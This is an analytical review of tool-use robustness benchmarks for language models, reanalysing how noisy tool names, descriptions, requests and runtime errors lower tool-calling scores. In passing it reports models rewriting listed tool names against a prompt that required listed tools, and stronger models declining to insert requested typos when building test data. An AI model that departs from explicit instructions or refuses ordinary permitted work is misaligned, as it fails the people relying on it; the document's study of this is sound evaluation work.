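Ye and colleagues ran RoTBench on six models that are now several generations old, so the 2024 scores are not a guide to current systems. Two were OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, and the other four were open models trained specifically to use tools. Researchers at Tsinghua University made both versions of ToolLLaMA-2-7B by training Meta's LLaMA-2 on examples that covered more than 16,000 tools. Both versions of NexusRaven-13B, from the company Nexusflow, are built on CodeLLaMA, a model for writing programs, and write their tool calls as code.

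The GPT and ToolLLaMA models shared a prompt in the ReAct format, in which a thought precedes each action. The prompt limited each thought to three sentences and required the models to use one of the listed tools. For the NexusRaven models, Ye and colleagues used the shorter prompts that the models' developers recommend. Three students worked independently to provide the human baseline.

### The 2024 scores

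The table shows the percentage of cases that GPT-4, the second version of ToolLLaMA and the students got right. The scores for content filling are cumulative.

| Environment | GPT-4, tool selection | GPT-4, content filling | ToolLLaMA-v2, tool selection | ToolLLaMA-v2, content filling | Students, tool selection | Students, content filling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 80.00 | 40.00 | 70.48 | 25.71 | 88.57 | 74.29 |
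| Slight | 77.14 | 35.71 | 65.71 | 23.81 | 88.57 | 74.29 |
| Medium | 84.29 | 46.19 | 59.52 | 20.95 | 88.57 | 71.43 |
| Heavy | 60.00 | 25.24 | 46.67 | 14.76 | 85.71 | 68.57 |
| Union | 58.10 | 30.48 | 43.81 | 16.19 | 85.71 | 71.43 |

The six models' mean score for tool selection fell from 70.2% in Clean to 49.8% in Union, a drop of 20.32 points, while the students' score fell by 2.86 points. Most of the models' loss came with Heavy noise, where their mean was 52.1%, compared with 64.8% in Slight and 66.0% in Medium. GPT-4 lost 22 points between Clean and Union, far too many to put down to chance, but its four-point gain from Clean to Medium could easily be luck.

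The students probably answered only about 35 questions in each environment, perhaps five from each of the seven areas. All fifteen of their scores, across five environments and three stages, are multiples of 1/35, which would be very unlikely if they had answered all 105 or 210 cases in each environment. With 35 questions, the fall of 2.86 points would be a single question, and the difference between two environments would have a margin of error of about 15 points, so a real fall of ten points could have gone unnoticed. The students' score fell further at parameter identification, from 88.57% in Clean to 80.00% in Heavy. Still, sampling error is unlikely to explain their 28-point lead over GPT-4 at tool selection in Union.

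Scores for a single area are even less reliable, because Clean and Union have only 15 cases per area. In application control, the first version of ToolLLaMA's content-filling score rose from 20% in Clean to 40% in Union, or from three cases to six. Ye and colleagues suggest that this model does better when the list contains only two tools besides the ones for asking the user a question and finishing the task. That might explain why it beat GPT-4 in this area, but it doesn't explain the rise from Clean to Union, because the lists are equally long in both.

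### Testing the differences against chance

Ye and colleagues used Welch's ANOVA to test whether the models' content-filling scores differed across the five environments by more than chance. An ANOVA, or analysis of variance, calculates F, the ratio of the variation between the environments' average scores to the variation among individual scores within each environment. If noise made no difference, F would usually be close to 1. The P-value is the probability of getting an F at least as large as the observed one if noise made no difference. Welch's version does not assume that scores vary equally in every environment.

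Five of the six models had P-values below 0.05, the usual threshold, ranging from 0.04 for the first version of ToolLLaMA to 0.00002 for GPT-3.5-turbo. The exception was the first version of NexusRaven, with a P-value of 0.56. It never got more than 3.33% of calls completely right, so noise could barely lower its score. For the students, F was 0.04 and P was 1.00, so the test showed no sign of an effect, although it could have missed one because the sample was small.

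The test does not show which environments differ or in which direction. GPT-4's unusually high score in Medium adds about as much to its F statistic as its low score in Heavy does, so a significant result does not by itself show that noise lowered the score.

Recalculating from the published percentages, with each case treated as a separate observation, reproduces only some of these results. The F for the first version of NexusRaven matches the reported 0.76, but the F for the second version is about 2.7, not the reported 6.01. For the second version of ToolLLaMA, F is about 2.3, not 3.28, which raises the P-value from 0.01 to about 0.06. Nothing in the paper explains these differences. In the recalculation, four of the six models varied significantly, and the two GPT models are still the clearest cases.

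### Tool names and parameters

Ye and colleagues also found that noise in tool names lowered the models' average scores from the Clean level more than parameter noise did at all three stages. Parameter noise barely affected tool selection.

Part of this result follows from the cumulative scoring, which carries any harm from a noisy tool name through to the final score. But the design also favours the opposite result, because in Slight and Medium parameter noise affects the correct tool more often than tool-name noise does. Parameter noise still did less damage, so the conclusion is probably sound.

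The published scores also give a rough estimate of how much each kind of tool-name noise lowered tool-selection scores. In Slight, Medium and Heavy, half of the cases have noise only in the parameters. If that noise doesn't affect tool selection, the models should score the same on those cases as in Clean, and their score on the other half is twice the overall score minus the Clean score. For Heavy, that is 2 × 52.1 − 70.2, or about 34%.

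| Environment | Mean tool selection, all cases | Estimated mean, tool-name cases only | Estimated loss from Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | 64.8% | 59% | 11 points |
| Medium | 66.0% | 62% | 8 points |
| Heavy | 52.1% | 34% | 36 points |

Heavy noise changes the correct tool's name more often, but that accounts for only part of its larger effect. Slight and Medium rename the correct tool in about half of these cases. A shuffle renames it in about seven out of eight, since RoTBench's lists average 8.5 tools, according to Ye, Jiang and colleagues. Dividing each loss by the share of cases affected gives about 22 points for a misspelled name, 17 for a reversed or random one and 41, about twice as much, for a name that belongs to another tool. These figures assume that changes to the other tools' names don't matter.

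### Names that the models corrected

GPT-3.5-turbo chose the correct tool in 59.05% of Slight cases and 69.52% of Medium cases, and GPT-4 did so in 77.14% and 84.29%. GPT-4's difference of 15 cases out of 210 is at the edge of what chance could produce, but GPT-3.5-turbo's is larger.

Ye and colleagues traced the lower Slight scores to noise correction, in which a model writes a correctly spelled name instead of the listed one, as when GPT-3.5-turbo turned "predOict_aTge" into "predict_age". They attributed 33.72% of GPT-3.5-turbo's tool-selection errors in Slight to noise correction, and 29.17% of GPT-4's.

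These percentages correspond to whole numbers of cases, so the models can be rescored as if the corrected names had been accepted. The last two columns below are recalculated from the published figures and do not appear in the paper. They assume that every corrected name belonged to the correct tool.

| Model | Clean score | Slight score | Errors in Slight | Errors from noise correction | Correct after rescoring | Rescored Slight score |
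|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 75.24% | 59.05% | 86 | 29 | 153 of 210 | 72.86% |
| GPT-4 | 80.00% | 77.14% | 48 | 14 | 176 of 210 | 83.81% |

After rescoring, GPT-4 is above its Clean score, but the difference is small enough to be chance, so misspelled names had no measurable effect on its ability to find the right tool. GPT-3.5-turbo regains nearly 14 of the 16 points it had lost.

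Noise correction was also more common than its share of the errors suggests. It can only happen when the correct tool's name is misspelled, as it is in about 52 of the 210 Slight cases. GPT-4 corrected the name in about a quarter of those cases and GPT-3.5-turbo in more than half.

The models did the same with parameters. Ye and colleagues attribute 33.85% of GPT-3.5-turbo's parameter errors to this, which matches 22 of the 65 cases where it chose the correct tool but got the parameters wrong. Counting those 22 as correct would raise its parameter score in Slight from 28.10% to 38.57%, still well below its 47.62% in Clean. For GPT-4 the figure is 22.83%, which does not match a whole number of its 69 cases of this kind. If it means about 16 cases, counting them as correct would raise GPT-4's score to about 52%, level with Clean.

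### Understanding or copying

When a model corrects a tool's name, it may have understood the tool but failed to copy the name, or it may never have read the name properly. One of GPT-4's errors suggests the first explanation. A user wanted a free social event with good accessibility, and the right tool was listed as "get_activty_by_ye", but GPT-4 wrote "get_activity_by_type". Neither the request nor the letters "ye" suggest "type", but the tool's description mentions finding an activity "with a given type". GPT-4 apparently combined the name and the description to work out what the developer meant.

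The "predict_age" example is less clear. The user asked, "Can you predict their ages?", so GPT-3.5-turbo could have made up a suitable name from the request with little use of the list. The published count doesn't separate invented names from corrected ones. Researchers could separate the two by testing tools whose names share no words with the request.

Ye and colleagues separately counted "tool hallucinations" across all five environments. GPT-3.5-turbo had 50 and GPT-4 had 23. If these include corrected names, which the paper does not specify, the corrections in Slight alone make up more than half of each total. The second version of NexusRaven had none and scored slightly higher in Slight (76.19%) than in Clean (73.33%), as one would expect if copying were the main difficulty. But the two ToolLLaMA models had 53 and 65, and neither did worse in Slight than in Medium, so hallucinated names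 must have other causes as well.

The call fails whether the model corrects a tool's name or chooses the wrong tool, so the distinction makes no difference to someone waiting for an answer. The prompt had also told the models to use one of the listed tools, so a corrected name breaks an instruction. RoTBench is right to count it as a failed call, but the score is misleading as a measure of understanding. The distinction matters most to a developer fixing the problem, because software outside the model can match "predict_age" to the nearest listed name but can't easily detect that a model has chosen the wrong tool. *ToolBottleneckBench* (2026) cites an example from ToolRobustBench, where repairing tool aliases raised success on one set of tasks from 21 out of 30 to all 30.

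### Scoring the third call

Ye and colleagues also scored GPT-4's third call after giving it the first two rounds as examples. Its average content-filling score across the five environments rose from 35.5% to 58.4%, but the five scores also spread further apart, with their standard deviation rising from 8.14 to 12.56. The team concluded that the examples had improved GPT-4's performance but not its robustness.

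That conclusion depends on measuring the spread in points. If every score had grown by the same proportion, the standard deviation would have reached 13.4, slightly above its actual value. As a share of the average score, the standard deviation fell from 23% to 21%, so by that measure GPT-4 was about as sensitive to noise as before.

The calls being compared also differ in more than the number of examples. By the third round, the model can see the results of earlier calls, and the only step left may sometimes be to call the "finish" tool with an answer. Some of the 22.91 points may therefore come from easier calls. Isolating the effect of the examples would have required scoring the same call with and without them.

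### The 2025 reruns

Two studies from 2025 ran RoTBench on newer models and published scores for every environment and all three stages. Ye, Jiang and colleagues tested 12 models before applying their own training method: Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and seven of Alibaba's open Qwen models. Nearly all the models in the other study, *ToLeaP*, are open. Its GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o rows both match RoTBench's 2024 scores throughout, so its only new result for a proprietary model is for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

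In the table of tool-selection scores below, the ToolLLaMA and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rows come from *ToLeaP*, and the others come from Ye, Jiang and colleagues.

| Model | Clean | Slight | Medium | Heavy | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolLLaMA-2-7B-v2 | 68.57 | 65.71 | 55.24 | 48.57 | 40.95 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 75.24 | 65.71 | 73.33 | 58.10 | 56.19 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.14 | 67.62 | 76.67 | 59.05 | 69.52 |
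| GPT-4o | 85.71 | 84.29 | 84.76 | 64.76 | 74.29 |
| Qwen3-14B, without reasoning | 81.90 | 82.86 | 82.86 | 62.38 | 69.52 |
| Qwen3-14B, with reasoning | 64.76 | 61.90 | 60.48 | 50.95 | 48.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.52 | 50.00 | 58.10 | 38.10 | 49.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.29 | 45.24 | 36.19 | 38.10 | 44.76 |

The ToolLLaMA row is a useful check because the model had not changed since 2024. Its tool-selection scores are all within about four points of the original ones, but content filling was less stable, rising from 25.71% to 35.24% in Clean. The two 2025 studies also agree fairly well. Both tested Qwen2.5 7B, 14B and 32B, and each model's average tool-selection score differed by only two or three points between the studies. A gap of that size between models tested in different studies is therefore weak evidence that one model is better.

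Misspelled and meaningless names no longer had much effect on GPT-4o and Qwen3-14B without reasoning, which both scored within about 1.5 points of their Clean results in Slight and Medium. In Heavy, each still scored about 20 points below its Clean result. By the same estimate as before, GPT-4o chose the correct tool in about 44% of the cases with shuffled names and Qwen3-14B in about 43%, compared with 40% for GPT-4 in 2024, so false names misled the newer models about as often as they had misled GPT-4.

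The dip in Slight persisted in some models. GPT-3.5-turbo again scored lower in Slight than in Medium, by 7.6 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed gaps of 9.0 and 8.1 points, so the pattern was not limited to OpenAI's models. Noise correction is the obvious explanation, but neither study counted corrected names.

Models still often failed to get a whole call right. GPT-4o scored 31.43% on content filling in Clean, below the older GPT-4's 40.00%, although the two studies used different prompt formats. The best Clean score in *ToLeaP* was 44.76%, from ToolACE-2-Llama-3.1-8B, a small model trained to use tools, which was still below the students' earlier score of 74.29%.

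### Low scores from strong models

The results for Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro may not reflect how well these models use tools. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the expected tool in only 36 of the 105 Clean cases, about half as many as ToolLLaMA, a much older and smaller model. Yet in the same study it had the highest scores of the 12 models on τ-bench and on ToolHop, a test of questions that need several tool calls in sequence. When it chose the expected tool in RoTBench, it identified the right parameters in 33 of 36 cases, while GPT-4o did so in 53 of 90.

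A general inability to use tools would not produce this pattern. Claude Sonnet 4 may have started with a different but reasonable tool, asked the user a question or answered without a tool. RoTBench scores all of these as zero. Ye, Jiang and colleagues don't break down the model's failures, so the cause is unknown.

They do discuss a similar pattern in the Qwen3 models, which can work with or without long written reasoning. Turning reasoning on lowered Qwen3-14B's tool-selection score in Clean from 81.90% to 64.76% but raised its ToolHop score from 24.19% to 40.10%. The team found that reasoning helped with multi-step problems and hurt with single-step ones. They suspect developers had tuned the reasoning mainly for mathematics.

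Whatever the cause, scores this low are weak evidence of how noise affects a model. If a model fails two thirds of the Clean cases for reasons unrelated to names, noise can cause new failures only in the remaining third. Claude Sonnet 4 even scored ten points higher in Union than in Clean, though a difference of that size could be chance.

Some of the lowest scores in *ToLeaP* probably reflect the format of the test. The chat version of Llama-2-7B chose no correct tools in Clean, while the version without chat training scored 29.52%. Chen and colleagues found that Llama 2 models and newer ones work best with different methods of supplying the prompt and reading the output, so a model can fail because of the method rather than its choice of tool.

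### Runs in 2026

No one appears to have published scores by noise level for the leading models of 2026. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) reuses RoTBench's tasks, but it applies its own 22 changes and reports the drop from clean performance for each, so its results can't be added to the table above. The newest proprietary models with a full set of RoTBench scores are Claude Sonnet 4 and the Gemini 2.5 models, whose Clean scores are too low to show much about noise. RoTBench's published results therefore don't show whether current models still follow a false name over an accurate description.

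## ToolRobustBench: severity fixed before any model is tested

ToolRobustBench appeared in August 2026 and covers newer proprietary models than RoTBench's published results do, including claude-sonnet-4-6 and gpt-5.4-mini. Unlike RoTBench, it gives every change a strength score, and it checked that the scores rose from light to heavy noise before testing any model.

### Sixteen tools and 48 tasks

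ToolRobustBench's 40 tools are small programs written for the benchmark, in 12 groups such as weather, travel, email and databases. They run locally and always return the same output for the same input, so an outage or a changed website cannot affect a score. The main experiment uses 16 of the tools, chosen at random, and 48 tasks that each need only one call. The success rates for individual tools are consistent with three tasks per tool.

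In one task, a user wants to go from a hotel to an expo by metro and asks for the route, "not just the time". The correct tool is calculate_route, which returns a trip of 9 km and 22 minutes. A similar tool, estimate_travel_time, takes the same three parameters, so a model that picks it can fill in every value correctly and still fail.

The benchmark has 14 kinds of noise in four families.

| Family | What changes | Kinds of noise |
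|---|---|---|
| Interface | Tool names and descriptions | Unfamiliar name; vaguer description; neighbouring tools made more alike |
| User request | The wording of the task | Indirect wording; missing details; distracting content; conflicting instructions |
| Returned output | The result, after the tool has run | Rearranged structure; missing evidence; wrong values; competing results |
| Runtime | Reports on how the call went | Unavailable service; inconsistent attempts; unclear error messages |

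Only the interface family resembles the noise in RoTBench. The other three let readers compare the effect of name noise with that of other problems in a tool call.

Each of the 14 kinds of noise comes in light, medium and heavy versions of all 48 tasks, which makes 2,016 noisy cases per model. Each of the four noise families also has its own clean run of the 48 tasks, which adds 192 cases. Across seven models, that makes 2,208 × 7 = 15,456 records. ToolRobustBench applies the chosen change to every case in a noisy condition and uses the same tasks at every level, whereas RoTBench's noise often misses the correct tool. A falling score in ToolRobustBench is therefore much less likely to result from noise being applied unevenly.

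### How the severity score works

An operator is a single editing rule, such as "replace the tool's name with a readable alias". ToolRobustBench assigns each operator a strength score based on how much information it removes. For changes to requests, outputs and runtime reports, a noisy version's score is the sum of its operators' scores. For example, if a vague quantity counted as 1 and a distracting sentence as 2, a request with both would score 3.

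For interface changes, the severity score has a further component. A program measures how much the name has changed, how many words of the description remain, whether alternative names have been removed and how similar the neighbouring tools have become. Two renamings with the same operator can therefore receive different scores if one keeps more of the original wording.

The levels usually build on one another. A light version applies one weak operator and leaves the right answer easy to recover. A medium version applies either a stronger operator or the light one plus a change that amplifies it. A heavy version applies the strongest operator for that kind of noise, often on top of the medium change.

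Before the run, a program scores every version and stops with an error unless the light version scores below the medium one and the medium below the heavy one. It also checks that the light version contains some noise and that no version contains another kind of noise.

Renaming shows the progression most clearly. The names below are invented, but they follow the benchmark's three types.

| Level | Name of the weather tool | Type of name |
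|---|---|---|
| Clean | get_weather | Original |
| Light | fetch_local_forecast | Readable alias |
| Medium | wx_query | Semi-opaque identifier |
| Heavy | svc_env_0417 | Internal-looking code |

A call to any of the four names reaches the same function. At the light level, a model can choose the tool by its name without reading the description. At the medium level, it has to guess that "wx" is short for weather, and at the heavy level, the name gives almost no information about what the tool does.

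This is closer to a true scale than RoTBench's levels, because the operation stays the same and only its strength increases. But the operator scores are the designers' estimates. The check can confirm that a heavy version has a higher score than a medium one, but not that the score measures difficulty. It also compares levels only within one kind of noise, so a heavy renaming and a heavy loss of evidence may not be equally severe.

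### Why accuracy need not fall in step

The team warns that a higher severity score does not guarantee a lower success rate. Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in 62 of 144 runtime cases (43.1%) at the medium level and 80 of 144 (55.6%) at the heavy level. The team says an explicit failure can be easier to classify than a confusing mixture of old and partial results, despite its higher severity score.

An experiment on a different benchmark supports this explanation. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) made tools fail once in the middle of longer tasks and recorded whether six models detected the failure. The models treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the call had succeeded.

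The damage a fault did had little to do with how often the models noticed it. They noticed each fault in about 91% of trials, but 39.9% of runs ended in the same state as a fault-free run after a tool disappeared, compared with 59.6% after a timeout. A severity score based on how much information a change removes could fail to reflect this difference, because removing more information sometimes makes the fault more obvious.

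For the interface family as a whole, all seven models did worse at medium severity than at light, and worse still at heavy, in line with the severity scores.

### Results by level and family

Mean success across all four families fell from 97.9% in the clean condition to 86.9% at light severity, 72.4% at medium and 49.1% at heavy. Names and descriptions account for little of this drop. The family rows below are averages recalculated from the seven models' published scores.

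| Family | Clean | Light | Medium | Heavy | Mean of the noisy levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interface | 99.4% | 99.5% | 91.9% | 84.1% | 91.8% |
| User request | 98.8% | 95.8% | 86.6% | 49.4% | 77.3% |
| Returned output | 95.5% | 62.0% | 52.8% | 21.6% | 45.5% |
| Runtime | 97.9% | 95.4% | 60.3% | 50.6% | 68.8% |
| All records | 97.9% | 86.9% | 72.4% | 49.1% | |

Every model did worst on the family of noise in the returned output, and none reached 60% on it. The hardest single kind was missing evidence, in which fields disappear from a result. Mean success there was 14.2%, though some of those cases may have no recoverable answer. A person who judged 60 of them from the damaged result alone could recover at least part of the answer in all 20 light cases, 14 of 20 medium ones and 7 of 20 heavy ones. Only one of the 48 heavy cases in the full test was solved by any model.

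It is unfair to penalize a model for not using evidence that is no longer there, so the heavy-level score for this kind of noise is a poor measure of robustness. Leaving out these cases would change the overall result only slightly, raising mean success at the heavy level from 49.1% to about 53%.

The mean success rate over the three noisy levels was 93.0% with renaming alone, 92.7% with vaguer descriptions, and about 90% when neighbouring tools were made more alike.

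Renaming did almost no harm at the light level, which uses readable aliases, but it caused more failures at the medium and heavy levels. The average for renaming corresponds to 71 failures in 1,008 cases. The seven models together failed only five light cases in the whole interface family, so at least 66 of the 71 failures came from the 672 medium and heavy renamings. Success on those was therefore about 90%.

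Claude-sonnet-4-6 scored 100% on the interface family in the clean and light conditions, 97.2% at medium and 93.1% at heavy, where it failed 10 of 144 cases. At the heavy level, gpt-5.4-mini failed 39 cases and scored 72.9%.

### Have names stopped mattering?

These results suggest that many models in use in 2026 can find a tool under an unfamiliar name if its description is sound. GPT-4o and Qwen3-14B already showed some of this ability in RoTBench, where meaningless names barely lowered their scores. *ToolRobustBench* shows that code-like names still cause some failures, more often in some models than in others.

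*Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026) also found weak effects when tools differed only in name. It estimated the name's influence in 29 comparisons and could distinguish it from zero in only six. In 79% to 96% of trials on one task, four of the models picked whichever tool came first. Either tool would do the job, so the test measures only whether a name makes a model prefer a tool. A model with no preference between two good names could still choose the wrong tool when the only suitable one has a strange name.

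Other evidence from 2026 suggests the opposite. In *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct tool with an equivalent one under a different name. This raised the rate at which four recent strong models chose a wrong or unavailable tool from 3.9%–8.6% to 19.6%–31.4%. An equivalent tool can differ in more than its name, but the name probably matters most. In the small open model Qwen-3.5-9B, the replacement raised the error rate from 19.4% to 47.5%, while rewriting only the description raised it to 29.3%.

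Qi and colleagues also removed the tool list and asked six models ten times per request which tool they would call. On average, 61% to 78% of the ten answers named the same tool. When the real list contained a different name, errors were most common on the requests that had drawn the most consistent answers. The harm from an unfamiliar name may therefore range from little to a lot, depending on how consistently the model produces a different name without the list. The 93.0% for renaming in ToolRobustBench is an average over 48 tasks and 16 tools, and another set of tools could easily give a lower figure.

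### Why the scores can't be set beside RoTBench's

The 84.1% at ToolRobustBench's heavy level is not evidence of improvement over the 52.1% that the 2024 models averaged for tool selection in RoTBench's Heavy environment, because the two levels contain different noise. Ye and colleagues shuffled real names among the tools in RoTBench, whereas ToolRobustBench's renaming operator replaces a name with a less informative one and never with the name of another tool. ToolRobustBench's nearest equivalent to shuffling makes neighbouring tools look more alike, which makes the right tool harder to identify without pointing to a wrong one.

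False names lowered scores the most in RoTBench, and they still affect at least some newer models. When *One Task, Many Interfaces* ran RoTBench on Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, the model's content-filling score fell from 53.3% in Clean to 32.9% in Heavy. ToolRobustBench has no comparable test, so its results don't show whether claude-sonnet-4-6 would follow a false name over an accurate description.

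The tasks also differ in difficulty. The models tested on ToolRobustBench succeeded in 97.9% of clean cases, whereas the students who took RoTBench got only 74.29% of their calls completely right. RoTBench accepts only one labelled first call, even for requests that need several calls. Each ToolRobustBench task needs one call, and the team ran the correct call beforehand to establish the expected result. Noise in the tool list may also reduce a model's accuracy less when the clean tasks are easier for it.

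### Tracing a failure back to its first fault

ToolRobustBench divides a call into five stages:

1. Tool selection: choosing the correct tool.
2. Schema grounding: matching the task to what the tool's description and parameters say.
3. Argument binding: giving each parameter the right value.
4. Feedback handling: interpreting the returned output or error.
5. End-to-end success: reaching the expected result.

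When a task fails, the scoring program records the visible error and traces it back to the earliest stage that went wrong. Suppose a model calls estimate_travel_time for the metro trip, receives a duration and tells the user that no route is available. The visible error is in the final answer, but the program attributes the failure to tool selection. A failure counts as a cascade if the visible error and its source occur at different stages.

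RoTBench's cumulative scores don't label the source of a failure in this way. In ToolRobustBench, 87 of 247 interface failures (35.2%) were cascades. The program attributed 89.1% of all interface failures to the choice of tool, including many that first appeared as wrong values or failed calls. Noise in the returned output almost never caused a cascade, because the earlier stages were already complete.

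To test the labels, the team took 98 failures and asked whether correcting the blamed stage would have saved the task. It would have in 71 cases. But correction was bound to work in the 48 cases where only one stage had failed, and bound not to in the 22 where several stages had failed independently. Only the remaining 28 cases, which were cascades, really tested the labels, and the correction worked in 23 of them.

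Human annotators checked the scoring program on 140 records, ten from each kind of noise, without seeing the program's labels. On the 86 records with a clear human judgement, they agreed with the program 89.5% of the time on whether the task had succeeded and 81.4% of the time on the source of the error. On a separate set of 30 deliberately ambiguous failures, average agreement was 74.2%. The labels are good enough to show that most interface failures begin with tool selection, but a difference of a few percentage points between two kinds of error could come from labelling errors.

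A more basic objection is that the model may not be at fault. Models run inside a harness, the software that passes them the tools and limits the length and number of their replies. *ToolBottleneckBench* describes a model whose reply reaches the length limit before it names a tool. A program that checks the stages in order would record this as a failure of tool selection. In that benchmark, 91.5% of the failures that its exact grader scored ended at a harness limit. Using the first failed step to identify which of three difficulties the designers had added was 53.4% accurate, compared with 54.8% for a simple count of tool calls and 33.3% for guessing.

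Those tasks were much longer than ToolRobustBench's single calls, so limits on length and number were more likely to interfere. Replies with no call were also fairly rare in ToolRobustBench. The objection is therefore weaker here, though it would matter if someone applied the same five stages to long tasks.

### Adding the missing names

The stage labels suggest where a repair should help. If interface noise mainly disrupts tool selection, a model should recover once it can recognise the tools again. ToolRobustBench tested this with gpt-5.4-mini on 30 interface tasks by printing an explicit alias beside each altered name. Success rose from 21 tasks to all 30, a change that would happen by chance only about once in 250 trials if the aliases made no difference.

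The result is good evidence that the altered names and descriptions caused the failures and that the model could otherwise do the tasks. It is weaker evidence for a practical remedy, because an alias close to the original name largely undoes the noise, and a developer who knows a clear name for a tool could already use it.

The team also tried a repair that should fail according to the labels. On 30 tasks with noise in the user's request, many failures that looked like wrong values had begun with the wrong tool. Telling gpt-5.4-mini to reason step by step about the parameters left its score unchanged at 21 out of 30. As *ToolBottleneckBench* points out, this repair and the alias test used different sets of tasks, so they are not a controlled comparison despite the matching scores. The team did not report the obvious cross-check of trying the reasoning instructions on the interface tasks and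 the aliases on the user-request tasks.

### Two kinds of noise at once

A real tool can have a bad name while the service behind it also returns poor results. ToolRobustBench combines noise from different families in five pairs, three of which include an interface change, and tests each pair on 16 cases per model at the medium and heavy levels.

| Level | Both kinds together | The more harmful kind alone | Mean of the two kinds alone |
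|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 44.8% | 62.1% | 75.4% |
| Heavy | 20.0% | 29.2% | 50.7% |

ToolRobustBench concludes that different kinds of noise often make each other worse. A combined score below the score for the more harmful kind alone doesn't establish this, because two independent causes of failure would also produce one. At the medium level, agents averaged 62.1% with the more harmful kind alone, and the averages imply about 88.7% with the less harmful kind alone. If the two caused failures independently, agents would score roughly 62.1% × 88.7% = 55% with both, clearly above the actual 44.8%. At the heavy level, the same calculation gives 21%, close to the observed 20.0%. This check is rough because it multiplies averages instead of comparing each model and pair separately, but it supports an added interaction only for medium noise.

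One of the most damaging pairs combined similar neighbouring tools with competing results. A model that was unsure which tool to call then had to choose among several plausible answers. By contrast, models scored 11.4 points higher when heavy noise in descriptions was combined with distracting requests than they did under the more harmful of the two alone. The team attributes such reversals to scores that were already near zero or to combinations that made the problem more obvious. The team also excluded mixtures on which nearly every model failed, so the five pairs are not a fair sample of all combinations.

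### Limits of the test

The 15,456 records all come from the same 48 tasks, so a few awkward tasks could account for many of the 247 interface failures, and the number of records makes the averages look more precise than they are. The seven models include two from the older Gemini 2.5 series and several smaller, cheaper models, so they are not a sample of the strongest systems of 2026.

The team accessed the models through different providers, whose tool-call formats may have affected the results. The team expects the broad finding, that clean scores do not predict performance under noise, to hold for live services, but not the exact success rates. Live services add logins, usage limits and actions with lasting effects. The benchmark also has no tasks in which one tool's output becomes another's input, so it does not test what happens when a model picks the wrong tool early in a long task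 and builds on the result.

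## Tests modelled on faults reported in deployed systems

RoTBench and ToolRobustBench use invented noise, which may not resemble the faults in real tool lists. In *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling*, Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor (2025) consider RoTBench limited evidence about real use, because developers usually control how accurate and detailed their tools' names and descriptions are. A developer who notices a tool called "predOict_aTge" can rename it. This argument is good for a company's own tools but weaker for an application that pools tools from other people's MCP servers, because its developer must accept the names those servers supply.

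Another approach starts from faults that people have already encountered. The most detailed such suite is *AgentRobustBench*, which first appeared in May 2026 as RobustBench-TC, under the title *When Simulation Lies*.

### From issue reports to 22 kinds of noise

The team took 199 single-turn tasks from five existing benchmarks, including 21 from RoTBench and 51 from ToolEyes. It made noisy versions of them with 22 kinds of noise, which gave 3,522 cases. For each kind, the team cites a published study or an issue reported on GitHub. The kinds fall into four groups.

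| Group | What changes | Kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | The user's request, or the descriptions of tools and parameters | Typing errors in the request; rephrased request; rephrased tool descriptions; rephrased parameter descriptions |
| Candidates | The list of tools | Five kinds of duplicate name; several similar tools |
| Metadata | The names and stated costs or speeds of two nearly identical tools | Misleading suffix, neutral suffix and abbreviated name, each in a cost version and a speed version |
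| Runtime | The response to the model's first call | Timeout; rate limit; failed login; server error; unreadable response; response in an unexpected format |

The typing errors are in the user's request ("Fidn a Lndscape Architect"), not the tools' names, so they test something different from RoTBench's Slight level. The team used an older model, gpt-4o-mini, to write them because stronger models tended to silently correct the errors or refuse to add any.

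In one of the GitHub issues, the model copied a misspelling from a user's request into a tool name, and LlamaIndex crashed. In another, two MCP servers offered tools with the same name, and OpenAI's software for building agents froze. Some issues concern descriptions, which RoTBench assumes are correct. The description of one parameter in a log-search tool gave "1h ago" as a default, so agents sent that text, which the tool could not read.

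The team rechecked its issues and replaced two that were about something else. It also acknowledges that four kinds, including both with abbreviated names, have no issue that matches them exactly. Some of the other matches are loose too. OpenAI's software froze because of a fault in the program, but the benchmark tests whether a model can tell the two tools apart. The timeout issue describes a program that waits forever because it has no time limit, whereas the benchmark sends the model a clear message that the call timed out. The server-error issue comes from someone running another benchmark, not from a deployed product.

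Many models will never receive two tools with the same name. According to Microsoft Research's *Tool-space Interference*, model providers reject requests that contain duplicates, so applications have had to devise workarounds, such as putting the server's name before the tool's. Vaughan (2026) writes in *MCP Tool Namespacing and Wall Time Tracking in Codex CLI* that OpenAI's agent software raises an error when names collide, and that some other programs keep the tool from whichever server connected first. The duplicate-name tests are therefore most relevant to applications that write the tool list into the prompt as ordinary text. In other applications, near-duplicates such as "search" and "web_search" are the more likely problem, since no program rejects them.

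### Duplicate, misleading and abbreviated names

When a list contains two tools called find_trains, only the parameters in a call show which one the model selected. In the five kinds of duplicate, the extra tool has either no parameters or the wrong ones, and its description may be correct, missing or swapped. The model succeeds if it fills in the real tool's parameters.

The suffix kinds add a preference to the request, such as "Please use a cost-effective option." In an invented example, the list might contain find_trains and find_trains_Budget, whose description gives it the higher cost. The correct tool is find_trains, and a model that relies on the name will choose the wrong one. The neutral version replaces "Budget" with "1", which gives no hint about cost. The speed version uses "Fast" in the same way.

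The tests that use abbreviations are harder to justify. In one published case, the user asks for the capital of Brazil, and the clean tool list contains country_info.capital. The noisy list keeps that tool and adds cou_info.cap, which becomes the only correct answer. A model that called country_info.capital with "Brazil" scored zero, although nothing in the request favours the abbreviated tool. The team calls this name bias, because only the description identifies the tool that the answer key accepts. But a user who wanted to know the capital would have no reason to object to the model's choice.

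### Results for 21 models

The team tested OpenAI's o4-mini and 20 open models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. The team had trained two of the open models itself, using noisy examples. None of the 21 models is among the strongest of 2026.

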